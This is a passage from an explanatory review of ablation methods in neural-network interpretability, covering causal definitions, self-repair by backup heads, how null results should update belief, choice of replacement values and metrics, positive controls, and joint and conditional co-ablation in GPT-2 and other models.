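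- The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may cause a forest fire, but dropping a match and sneezing does not count as a cause.

In one of their examples, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Removing one match alone would therefore not prevent the fire. But if we set the second match to "not dropped", whether the forest burns depends on the first match. The first match is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Likewise, A and B are both causes in the OR table, because ablating either one changes the output from 1 to 0 when the other is already ablated.

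For Suzy and Billy, the equations have to include whose stone hits. Suzy's stone hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle breaks if either stone hits. Billy's stone did not actually hit, so we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause.

Billy's throw fails the test. If we set Suzy's throw to "no", whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw. But his stone actually missed, and if we restore that fact, the bottle doesn't break even though he throws. The definition rules out setting Suzy's throw to "no" here because that creates a process that never took place.

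If the name movers correspond to Suzy and a fully dormant backup to Billy, the name movers are a cause of the answer and the backup isn't. We would establish this by holding the backup at its output from the intact run and then ablating the name movers. The definition therefore gives a sensible account of what produced this answer on this input, but not of everything the network contains, because the backup is a second copy of the mechanism whether or not it caused anything. Halpern and Pearl distinguish the backward-looking question of what caused an outcome in a given scenario from the forward-looking question of what could cause it.

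The settings that reveal a cause differ between the two kinds of redundancy. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later allowed variables to be held only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause under this definition. In the forest, however, the second match was dropped, and if we hold that fixed, the first match makes no difference. The definition therefore treats the two matches together as the cause and each match as "part of a cause". In a network, holding other components at their normal outputs can expose a cause that preempts a backup, but when two causes overdetermine a later component, a researcher has to change both to expose them.

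Halpern also shows that whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables we include. Suppose lightning strikes the forest at the same time as an arsonist drops a match, and we record whether the lightning, the match or both started the fire. Without the lightning there would still have been a fire, but it would have started in a different way, so the lightning now counts as a full cause. Similarly, a researcher who records only the model's answer after an ablation will miss a takeover by backup heads. Recording which heads contribute to the answer would reveal it.

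These definitions have more trouble with erasure. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. With the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so all versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because the antidote only countered a threat it had brought about. Halpern suggests the definition needs a further condition about which situations are normal.

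Ablating a head also changes nothing when a later component fully cancels the head's output. Holding that component at its normal output during the ablation makes the head look essential, even though its net contribution is zero, which an ordinary ablation measures correctly.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later revisions, including Sander Beckers's, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. On that account, too, both components in the OR table are causes, since each suffices alone. The accounts differ over difficult cases, but under any of them, a single null result is not enough to infer that the component was not a cause.

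### How far should a null result change our minds?

A null result can still be some evidence against a mechanism. How strong it is depends on how much more likely the result is without the mechanism than with it. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If *M* means that the model uses the mechanism, then

P(*M* | null) = P(null | *M*) × P(*M*) / [P(null | *M*) × P(*M*) + P(null | not *M*) × P(not *M*)]

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that a researcher thinks the mechanism is as likely as not, so P(*M*) = 0.5, and that if it exists, it is in the component under test. If there is no mechanism, an ablation gives a null result with probability 0.95, because it occasionally disturbs something else. If there is a mechanism and the network never repairs itself, the researcher misses it with probability 0.10, say because the measure is noisy. The probability of the mechanism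 after a null result is then

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

Now suppose that later components sometimes make up for the loss, which raises the probability of missing a real mechanism from 0.10 to 0.45. The same calculation gives

0.45 × 0.5 / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

The null result still makes the mechanism less likely, but a probability of about one in three is much too high to rule it out. With repair, the null result is only about twice as likely if there is no mechanism as if there is one, compared with 9.5 times as likely without repair. If the researcher had good reasons to expect the mechanism and started with a probability of 0.8, the probability after the null result would be 0.65 with repair and 0.30 without it.

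Self-repair weakens the evidence from a visible change much less than the evidence from an unchanged output. Allowing for repair, the probability of a visible change is 0.55 if the mechanism exists and 0.05 if it doesn't, so seeing one raises the probability of the mechanism from 0.5 to 0.92. Without repair, it would rise to 0.95.

Repeating the experiment on new prompts may not help much either, because repair may be a lasting property of the network. If each test were an independent chance to detect the mechanism, two null results would lower the probability that the mechanism exists to 0.18. Suppose instead that in 39% of cases where the mechanism exists, backups hide it on every prompt, and in the other 61% each test misses it with probability 0.10. A single test still misses it 45% of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.10 ≈ 0.45, but a second null result lowers the probability only from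 0.32 to 0.30.

We cannot calculate a replacement for 0.45 from the measured repair rates alone, because they measure how much of a lost contribution the network restores, while the chance of a null result also depends on the size of the contribution, the sensitivity of the measure and how a researcher chose the component. If repair were always complete, a null result would be about as likely with the mechanism as without it, and we would learn almost nothing from the experiment.

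### If the mechanism could be somewhere else

So far the calculation has assumed that the researcher knew where to look. If the mechanism exists in a component that nobody ablated, the experiment gives a null result just as often as if there were no mechanism at all, which is 0.95 in this example. Let *q* be the probability that an existing mechanism is in the component under test. Then

P(null | *M*) = *q* × 0.45 + (1 − *q*) × 0.95

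with 0.10 in place of 0.45 if there is no repair. The table starts from a probability of 0.5 in every case.

| Chance that the mechanism is in the tested component | Probability after a null result, without repair | Probability after a null result, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 144 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The last row is for a researcher who picks one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random. The null result barely changes the probability, and repair makes little difference, because the experiment was so unlikely to find the mechanism anyway. Even at 20%, the probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.47.

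Researchers seldom choose a head at random. If they have other strong evidence for one head, such as its large direct effect on the right name and its attention to that name, the case is close to the top row. But such evidence also makes the mechanism more likely to exist, so they should start from a probability above 0.5.

Ablating every component in turn may not show where a mechanism is. When a backup compensates fully, no single ablation can reveal the mechanism, as Gong and colleagues showed for dormant backups.

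### Where single ablations are still good evidence

Researchers can often learn a good deal from ablating one component. The main argument for the practice is Rushing and Nanda's point that the most important components should still stand out when repair is only partial.

The argument works best for components that contribute a lot on varied text, when the researcher measures logits and not just whether the answer is right. Whether ablation detects a weaker component depends on the cut-off. Suppose a researcher counts a component only if ablating it lowers the logit by at least 0.2. Without repair, the researcher would find every component that adds at least 0.2. If later components restore 70% of each loss, the researcher would find only those that add at least about 0.67.

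A network's effects come in degrees, while the stones and the bottle are all-or-nothing cases. Mueller argues that the comparison still holds because researchers usually apply a cut-off to decide what belongs in a circuit, which turns each effect into a yes or no.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts or with some kinds of ablation, as it was for the smaller Pythia models on the name task. Their argument also concerns sorting the components of a model that can clearly do the task, so something in it must be responsible. A researcher trying to show that a mechanism is absent has usually found nothing that stands out, and complete repair would produce the same result.

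Another defence, which Mueller accepts, is that joint causes in a network often add up instead of masking each other. If two heads each add 1 to the logit difference and nothing later reacts, ablating either one lowers it by 1, so a researcher can find both. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was already known. Chen and colleagues have since reported that OR gates in language models typically join several backup paths for one function. But an OR gate describes only how the output responds when inputs are removed. Overdetermination and preemption produce the same response, so this result doesn't show which of the two is common.

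The defence holds for components that write directly to the logits, as long as later components do not compensate. Additive ablation effects alone do not rule out compensation. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the effects of ablating the three name movers were additive, but their total was only about a ninth of the heads' direct contribution because repair had reduced each effect.

Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice, because 144 heads form more than 10,000 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. A researcher might also accept, then, that single ablations will miss some components. Mueller objects that the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will keep missing the same kinds.

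The name task supports this objection. Ablating the S-inhibition heads did far more damage than ablating the name movers. A researcher who went by damage alone would learn how the model steers attention away from the repeated name, but could miss a whole step of the mechanism, the heads that copy the right name. A first map of a circuit can reasonably omit some components, but a claim that no mechanism exists depends on the components that a search based on damage may miss.

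Finally, a component may not matter for some purposes if the model works without it. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. An engineer who wants to make a model smaller may only need to know that it works without the head. Even then, the result covers only that removal. For example, in the OR table, the model still works after deleting either A or B alone, but deleting both breaks it.

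Components with little effect on the output matter more to someone who wants to know how the model arrives at its answers or how it will behave on new inputs. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small model that can continue a numbered list. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in its fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their method kept only the parts of the model that affected the final prediction, so the feature appeared with no upstream inputs and its origin was unexplained.

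Mueller ran the same method again, but measured effects on the feature that promotes the next item instead of on the predicted word. This revealed earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences, which feed into the next-item feature. The model was computing "next number" over several layers, through steps whose effects on its final answer had been too weak to notice.

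## How do the replacement value, the measure and the prompts change the result?

An ablation's measured effect depends on both the network and choices the researcher makes beforehand. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that studies often don't state: the value that replaces the component's output, the measure of the model's output, and the reference inputs. A different choice can turn a null result into a large effect for the same component in the same model.

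### Four replacement values

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, so there is no reason to expect setting a component's output to zero to be a neutral way of removing it.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that the component normally supplies, while spoofing adds false information. For example, if a researcher replaces a head's output on the Mary and John sentence with its output on a sentence about Alice, the model loses the signal for "Mary" and also receives a signal for "Alice". Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component was contributing.

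Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the component's output with a single constant, the same for every input, that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

best constant = the value of *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction on input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its prediction with the component held at *a*, *L* measures how far apart these predictions are, and E is the average over the task's inputs. Li and Janson start *a* at the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

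No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant. The average damage from random replacements is an average of the damage each value would do as a constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

The table compares the methods in two ways. The third column comes from Li and Janson's tests of the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the name task. The last column shows how often the final normalisation offset part of the loss in the last-layer Pythia-160M head that Rushing and Nanda tested.

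| Method | Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Tokens on which normalisation favoured repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | 11.1% | 100% |
| Mean | average output over a dataset | 33.0% | 98.75% |
| Resample | output on a different input | 17.7% | 90.66% |
| Optimal | constant that does least damage | 100% | – |

For the median component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing, which can make a component look more important than it is. Zero ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, since it always triggered repair by normalisation in the Pythia head.

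Optimal ablation guards well against exaggerated effects, but it makes null results easier to get. If some constant helps later components compensate, the search for the best constant will settle on it. An unchanged output then means only that some fixed value can substitute for the component on these inputs.

Ahmad and colleagues describe another weakness of resample ablation in their true-or-false task. Replacing a neuron's activity on a true statement with its activity on another true statement changes almost nothing, while a replacement from a false statement reverses the neuron's signal. With random replacements from a balanced set, about half of the runs therefore barely ablate the neuron. Zero ablation can instead change the activity too much. If a neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, setting it to zero moves it by 5, which is two and a half times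 the difference in activity between the two statements.

The replacement value also matters when researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often this test gave a better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well. On a task about completing years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation when they compared the published name-task circuit with altered versions of it, with errors in 3.9% of pairs against 33.9%. They also used resampling to decide which circuit was really better, which probably makes resample ablation look more accurate than it is.

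### The same neurons, essential or idle

The clearest disagreement between methods is in Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected twelve neurons that, when set to zero, lowered the score of the right option relative to the wrong one. Setting all twelve to zero cut this margin by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons hardly changed it. On ten new questions, the selected neurons accounted for 24% of the margin.

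Yavuz then gave the twelve neurons the activity they had on other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. The neurons' activity was almost the same on every question. Its usual size was about 2.5, and it typically differed from its average by 0.12.

A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that these neurons are essential for answering the questions, while resampling alone would lead to the conclusion that they play no part. Both measurements are correct, because the model depends on a signal from these neurons that hardly varies from one question to the next. That signal is therefore unlikely to be what distinguishes Paris from Stockholm.

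The replacement was nearly identical to the original, so later components had almost nothing to compensate for, and self-repair played no part in this null result. Researchers can detect this problem by checking how far the replacement moved the component's output. They can also draw replacements from more varied text. The experiment doesn't identify what the neurons signal, but if they signalled that the prompt is a two-option question, for example, swapping activity between two-option questions would never reveal it.

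The methods can also give similar results. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For neurons selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B, the margin typically fell by 131% of its original size when their activations were replaced with zeros and by 137% when they were replaced with values from other questions. Both drops exceed 100%, so the wrong answer scored higher than the right one.

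Sometimes the ablation doesn't remove the intended head. In GPT-2, an attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before adding them to the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examines existing code that set a head-sized slice to zero after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

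### What counts as a change

Researchers measure the output in several ways. Some use the logit of the right token (the target logit), some the logit difference, and some check only whether the top answer changes. Others use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. These measures can disagree about the same ablation. Suppose that only two answers are possible:

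| | Logit of right answer | Logit of wrong answer | Logit difference | Loss | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.13 | right |
| Both logits fall | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.13 | right |
| Only the right answer's logit falls | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | right |
| Only the wrong answer's logit rises | 12 | 12.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | wrong |

The target logit falls most in the second row, even though no probability has changed there. It stays the same in the last row, although the model now gets the answer wrong. Checking only the top answer misses the change in the third row. The logit difference detects both real changes here, but it can also fail when there are more possible answers, because a third word may end up with a higher logit than the two being compared.

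Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ablated nine heads in the first four layers of Pythia 1B and measured 2,000 predictions on natural text. The average target logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19, and the share of correct top predictions fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the loss rose only from 5.96 to 6.01. A researcher who looked only at the loss might have called this a null result.

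Xu concludes that the heads matter for predicting the right token, and that later components rebuild enough of the output to keep the loss steady. Much of the gap could also have a simpler explanation. The loss depends on how the right token's logit compares with all the others. If that logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, the competing logits must have fallen by nearly as much. Most of the fall would then resemble the second row of the table. Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by subtracting the average logit before measuring.

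The fall in accuracy is harder to dismiss, since the model gave about a quarter fewer right answers. Either the model had only narrowly favored the right answer in many of those cases, or the ablation improved other predictions enough to offset the damage. Ablation can improve predictions in this test, since removing nine random heads lowered the loss by 0.24 on average. Xu recommends reporting loss, accuracy and target logit together, which is good advice whichever explanation is right.

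An ablation can also affect a model without lowering its accuracy. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small gets 0.0% of simple additions right, so no ablation can lower its score. It gets 99.5% right on a task of repeating four words, but the typical probability it gives the correct word is only about 44%. An ablation could lower that probability considerably while the correct word remained the most likely. Ablating one of the five most influential heads cut the probability by about a third on average, on examples not used to choose the heads.

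### Which prompts

Averaging over varied text can make an effect too small to notice. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest, ablating it lowers the average logit of the correct token by only 0.01, even without any repair.

Opposite effects can also cancel in an average. Xu ablated 22 heads in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and divided 2,000 predictions by which subnetworks the model had used. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on the 637 predictions that had been used to choose the heads, and rose by 1.2 points on the other 1,363. Over all 2,000, accuracy rose by about 0.3 points, which looks like no effect. The changes are small, and ablating random heads lowered accuracy about as much on the 637, so this example shows how effects can cancel but is weak evidence for any claim about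 OLMoE.

A narrow set of prompts avoids dilution but may not include any that use the mechanism. In the study of two-step questions, Yavuz also chose twelve neurons for each question and gave them the activity they had on its first step alone, such as naming the main character of *The Lion King*. The model then usually preferred the answer to the first step (in this example, "Simba") to the right answer ("Scar"). The margin between the two answers typically changed by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, depending on the model. When Yavuz made the corresponding swap in the same neurons on other two-step questions, the margin changed by only 9% to 18%, so a test on those questions alone would have shown little effect.

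### The smallest effect the experiment could have detected

"No significant change" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too small to detect it. A researcher can distinguish these by stating the largest effect that the data do not rule out.

Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.03 on average over 100 prompts, and the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√100 = 0.08. Such an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true average fall of 2.8 standard errors, or 0.22, so it would often miss anything smaller. Once the data are in, an upper limit on the average fall, at the usual 5% level, is

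0.03 + 1.645 × 0.08 ≈ 0.16

Reporting that the ablation lowers the logit difference by less than 0.16 is more informative than reporting no effect.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the narrowest range around chance that its data support. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so testing whether the effect differs from zero is not much use. Giving the range also avoids having to choose in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

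Such a bound applies to the total effect, so self-repair limits what it can establish about a component's direct contribution. If later components restore 70% of any loss, a total effect below 0.16 is compatible with a direct contribution of up to 0.16/0.3, or about 0.53. If they restore all of the loss, the bound places no limit on the direct contribution.

### Testing the method on a known mechanism

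A positive control tests a method on a case where the researcher already knows there is something to find. If the method finds nothing there, its null results elsewhere mean little.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests whether removing a false answer from the activations of the language model Minerva-7B brings back the true one. To check that the procedure removes an answer, the study also applies it to the true answer on 116 prompts that the model already gets right. The true answer disappeared on 99 of them, compared with 3 when the procedure removed a random direction of equal size. The model still wrote fluent sentences without the name, such as one attributing the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". This control shows that the procedure can remove a word the model is about to write, but not that it would detect a mechanism many layers earlier.

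Positive controls are especially useful when they fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether features learned by sparse autoencoders affect the predictions that their labels suggest. Ablation supported 45% of the features. To find out how much the test missed, the study also ablated directions that should influence the relevant word, calculated from the derivative of that word's logit. The test detected 90% of these control directions in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, ablating them often had the wrong effect, so the controls could not validate the test, and a feature's failure in that model is hard to interpret.

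The same study also tested features by switching them on where they were normally inactive. Seventy percent of the features passed at least one of the two tests, so nearly half of those that failed the ablation test passed the other.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Setting the five attention heads most associated with gene regulation to zero had no effect on how well the model predicted the results of altering genes. Ablating the MLP layer at layer 15 also had no effect, but ablating the one at layer 8 lowered the prediction score by 0.005, a small but statistically significant drop. The layer 8 result shows that damage can lower the score, but it doesn't establish that losing a few important attention heads would lower it detectably.

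Induction heads are a natural positive control in language models because researchers know what they do and can identify them by their behaviour. The control has to use the same model as the main experiment, because a method can pass in one model and fail in another, as it did in the two Pythia models. The choice of heads also matters. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, five induction heads identified by their behaviour accounted for 60.8% of the improvement on repeated text, while other heads that help with the same task had almost no effect individually.

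Even within one model, the known mechanism used to check an ablation method should be about as easy to replace as the suspected one. In GPT-2 small, ablating the induction heads of the name-task circuit does far more damage than ablating the name movers, the heads that copy the name. A researcher who had checked the method only on the induction heads might wrongly trust a null result for the name movers.

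## Does removing several components together expose the backup?

A component and its backup can both look dispensable if a researcher ablates them one at a time. Joint ablation removes both in the same forward pass, so neither can compensate for the other. Geneticists have used this approach for decades. *Synthetic lethal gene pairs*, a 2022 review, describes an early case in fruit flies of what geneticists call synthetic lethality. Flies with a mutation in only the *Bar* gene or only the *glass* gene survived, but flies with both died early in development.

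### Measuring the interaction

The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both, minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

The interaction is the effect of removing both components minus the effects of removing each one alone, where an effect is the fall in the model's score. If either component is enough for the right answer, as in an OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the model needs both, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If their contributions add up, it is 0.

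The same formula works for groups. In Gong and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the listed backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating both groups lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint damage appeared only when the researchers ablated both groups together. Random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects.

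A positive interaction doesn't always mean that one component backs up the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between L8H6, an S-inhibition head, and L10H7, the negative name mover. Ablating L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is missing. The interaction is −0.62 − (−1.25) = 0.63, which is larger than the 0.26 between the name movers and the backup head L10H2. But the two heads do different jobs. Ablating L10H7 probably has less effect without L8H6 because the name movers promote the right name less, which leaves L10H7 less to suppress.

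Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each earlier head that detects the repeated name. All 36 pairs had a negative interaction, meaning that each head matters less once the other is removed. We would expect this if the heads carry out successive steps in one process.

With more than two components, there is an interaction for every pair, every group of three and so on. Eleven heads have 2,036 interactions. A single joint ablation measures only their total, in which positive and negative interactions can cancel.

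### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues used joint ablation to check whether their circuit for the name task left anything out. They reasoned that a complete circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the full model. For any set *K* of heads in the circuit, they defined an incompleteness score:

incompleteness(*K*) = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

*F* is the average logit difference, and running the circuit means ablating every head outside it. In a complete circuit, the score is small for every possible *K*.

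Suppose a model contains two separate groups of heads, each able to do the whole task, and a researcher has found only the first. That group reproduces the model's answers when run alone, so it looks like a full explanation. But if the researcher removes the whole group from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly using the second group. The score is then large, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

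The published circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets *K*. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, then whole groups such as the name movers, and all the scores were small. They then built ten more sets by a greedy search, choosing one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The highest score among these was 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion, although a researcher who had tried only the first two kinds of set would have concluded that it was complete.

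A high score shows that the circuit and the model differ, but it doesn't identify the missing heads. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied the test to a circuit that Llama-7B uses to track entities in a text. The paper names backup heads as one possible cause of a high score, but the test can't confirm that.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to locate the missing heads. The researcher starts with a primary set *S*, the components already known to do the job, and measures the effect of ablating every other head twice, once with *S* in place and once with *S* ablated. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

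score(*u*) = *E*(effect of ablating *u* when *S* is ablated) − *E*(effect of ablating *u* in the intact model)

The subtraction removes the importance the head already had, so a head that matters equally with and without *S* scores 0. A backup that becomes important only when *S* is missing scores above 0.

The effect here is the change in the logits of all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. *E* turns these changes into one number by taking their variance, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model:

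*E*(*v*) = average over prompts of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

Here *v*ᵢ is the change in token *i*'s logit, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and *v̄* is the weighted average change. If an ablation lowers every logit by 3, *E* is 0, because no probability changes. If it lowers only one token's logit by 1, and that token has probability 0.5, *E* is 0.25.

This measure has the advantage that the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. In the name task, less than 1% of each listed backup's measured effect lay along the difference between the two names, so the method detects backups mostly by their effects on other words.

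The measure also does not distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. For example, L11H2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24 when the name movers are missing. A score that compares only the sizes of these effects would be negative, because 0.24 is smaller than 0.36.

The method also avoids measuring each interaction separately. Before the squaring in *E*, the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of *S*. With three name movers, each head has seven such interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair, and one with all three. Scoring the other 141 heads took 283 measurements. Measuring each head's interaction with each name mover separately would have taken 567 and missed the interactions that involve more than one name mover.

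### Why measurements of the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues' proof that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component uses a small made-up network with a primary path *q*, a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*. Each is 1 when present and 0 when ablated. The network's logits are

*z* = *z*₀ + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*] × *w*

where *z*₀ is fixed and *w* is the contribution that produces the right answer. The term (1 − *q*) switches the backup off while the primary path is active. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula at all.

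| Ablated | *q* | *b* | *n* | Amount of *w* in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant component | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Primary path | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary path and backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Primary path and irrelevant component | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact network, *b* and *n* have the same activity, and ablating either one changes nothing. The derivative of the output with respect to *b* is (1 − *q*)*w*, which is 0 when *q* is 1, and the derivative with respect to *n* is always 0. Any method that scores components by these three measurements must therefore give *b* and *n* the same score. Only the last two rows of the table distinguish them, and both require ablating two things at once.

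The proof covers methods that assess each component in isolation, so comparing components in the intact model could still give clues to the backups. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers finds the listed backups almost as reliably as conditional co-ablation does.

### How well does it find known backups?

Gong and colleagues tested several methods on the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

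| Method | When it measures a head's importance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact model | 0.603 |
| Best method based on derivatives | intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Difference between two derivative scores | both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, since the derivative method does almost as well once it makes the same comparison. The replacement value matters little. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.974 with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

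A ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can have many errors at the top when only 8 of 141 heads count as backups. The eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the listed backups, and the top twenty included six. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed, but a researcher can't treat every head near the top as a confirmed backup.

All eight listed backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a method could score well just by favouring late heads. When Gong and colleagues compared only heads within those layers, the AUC fell slightly, to 0.909.

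They also checked whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they selected the 16 that most resembled the name movers in how much damage removing them did, how far it shifted the model's predictions and how deep they were in the network. Using these sets as *S* gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Using the induction heads as *S* gave only 0.36, although removing them hurts performance on the task far more. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to a general disturbance of the network.

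### Does it complete the circuit?

To test whether the new heads filled the gap in the circuit, Gong and colleagues used a narrow form of the completeness test, in which *K* is always the three name movers. They compared how much ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit. Without any backups, the circuit's incompleteness was 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. The published circuit, with its eight listed backups, scored 0.30.

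A low score on this test doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones. When the researchers instead added the eight heads that had the largest effects once the name movers were removed, incompleteness fell even further, to 0.18, though only one of the eight was a listed backup. Heads with large effects can bring a circuit's total response closer to the model's without doing what the missing heads do.

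The researchers removed each set of heads together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the listed backups. Random heads again did only slightly worse than conditional co-ablation, though the difference was statistically reliable. The average gap in logit difference was 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for conditional co-ablation.

The evidence is weaker beyond the name movers. Across the four kinds of heads that Gong and colleagues ablated, the average rank correlation between a remaining head's score and how much its response protected the output was 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, but only 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The scores contain some information about repair, but far too little to predict which head will compensate.

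In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the researchers first removed the strongest induction heads. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation then did on average 6.7 times as much damage as removing random heads. A derivative method that used only the intact model did slightly better, at 6.9 times. Ordinary single ablation averaged 4.2 times, though it beat conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. So for this task, most of the heads that matter after the removal were already detectable before it, and measuring both before and after brought no clear benefit.

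### Searching again after deleting a circuit

A researcher can also delete a whole circuit and rerun the original search on what is left. If the network has a second circuit for the same task, the search might find it. Wang and colleagues did a version of this when they repeated path patching after ablating the name movers.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this design to study how models distinguish living from non-living things. The models completed sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. In four models with up to 4 billion parameters, the researchers searched for the circuit, the set of connections between components that carries this distinction. They measured each candidate circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the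 model's difference between the two sentences that the circuit can restore, and kept the smallest one that reached 85%.

When Punzo and colleagues deleted the circuit and searched again, no set of remaining connections restored more than 0.05% of the difference in any model. Deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections was nearly as destructive, and the best circuits found afterward restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. To check whether deleting any 20 important connections would do the same, they deleted other sets of 20 from the next 180 in the ranking. The most damaging of these deletions left faithfulness at 58%.

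They concluded that the search had found no strong, compact backup, but noted that a backup might consist of a much larger set of connections or appear only with different data or a different search objective.

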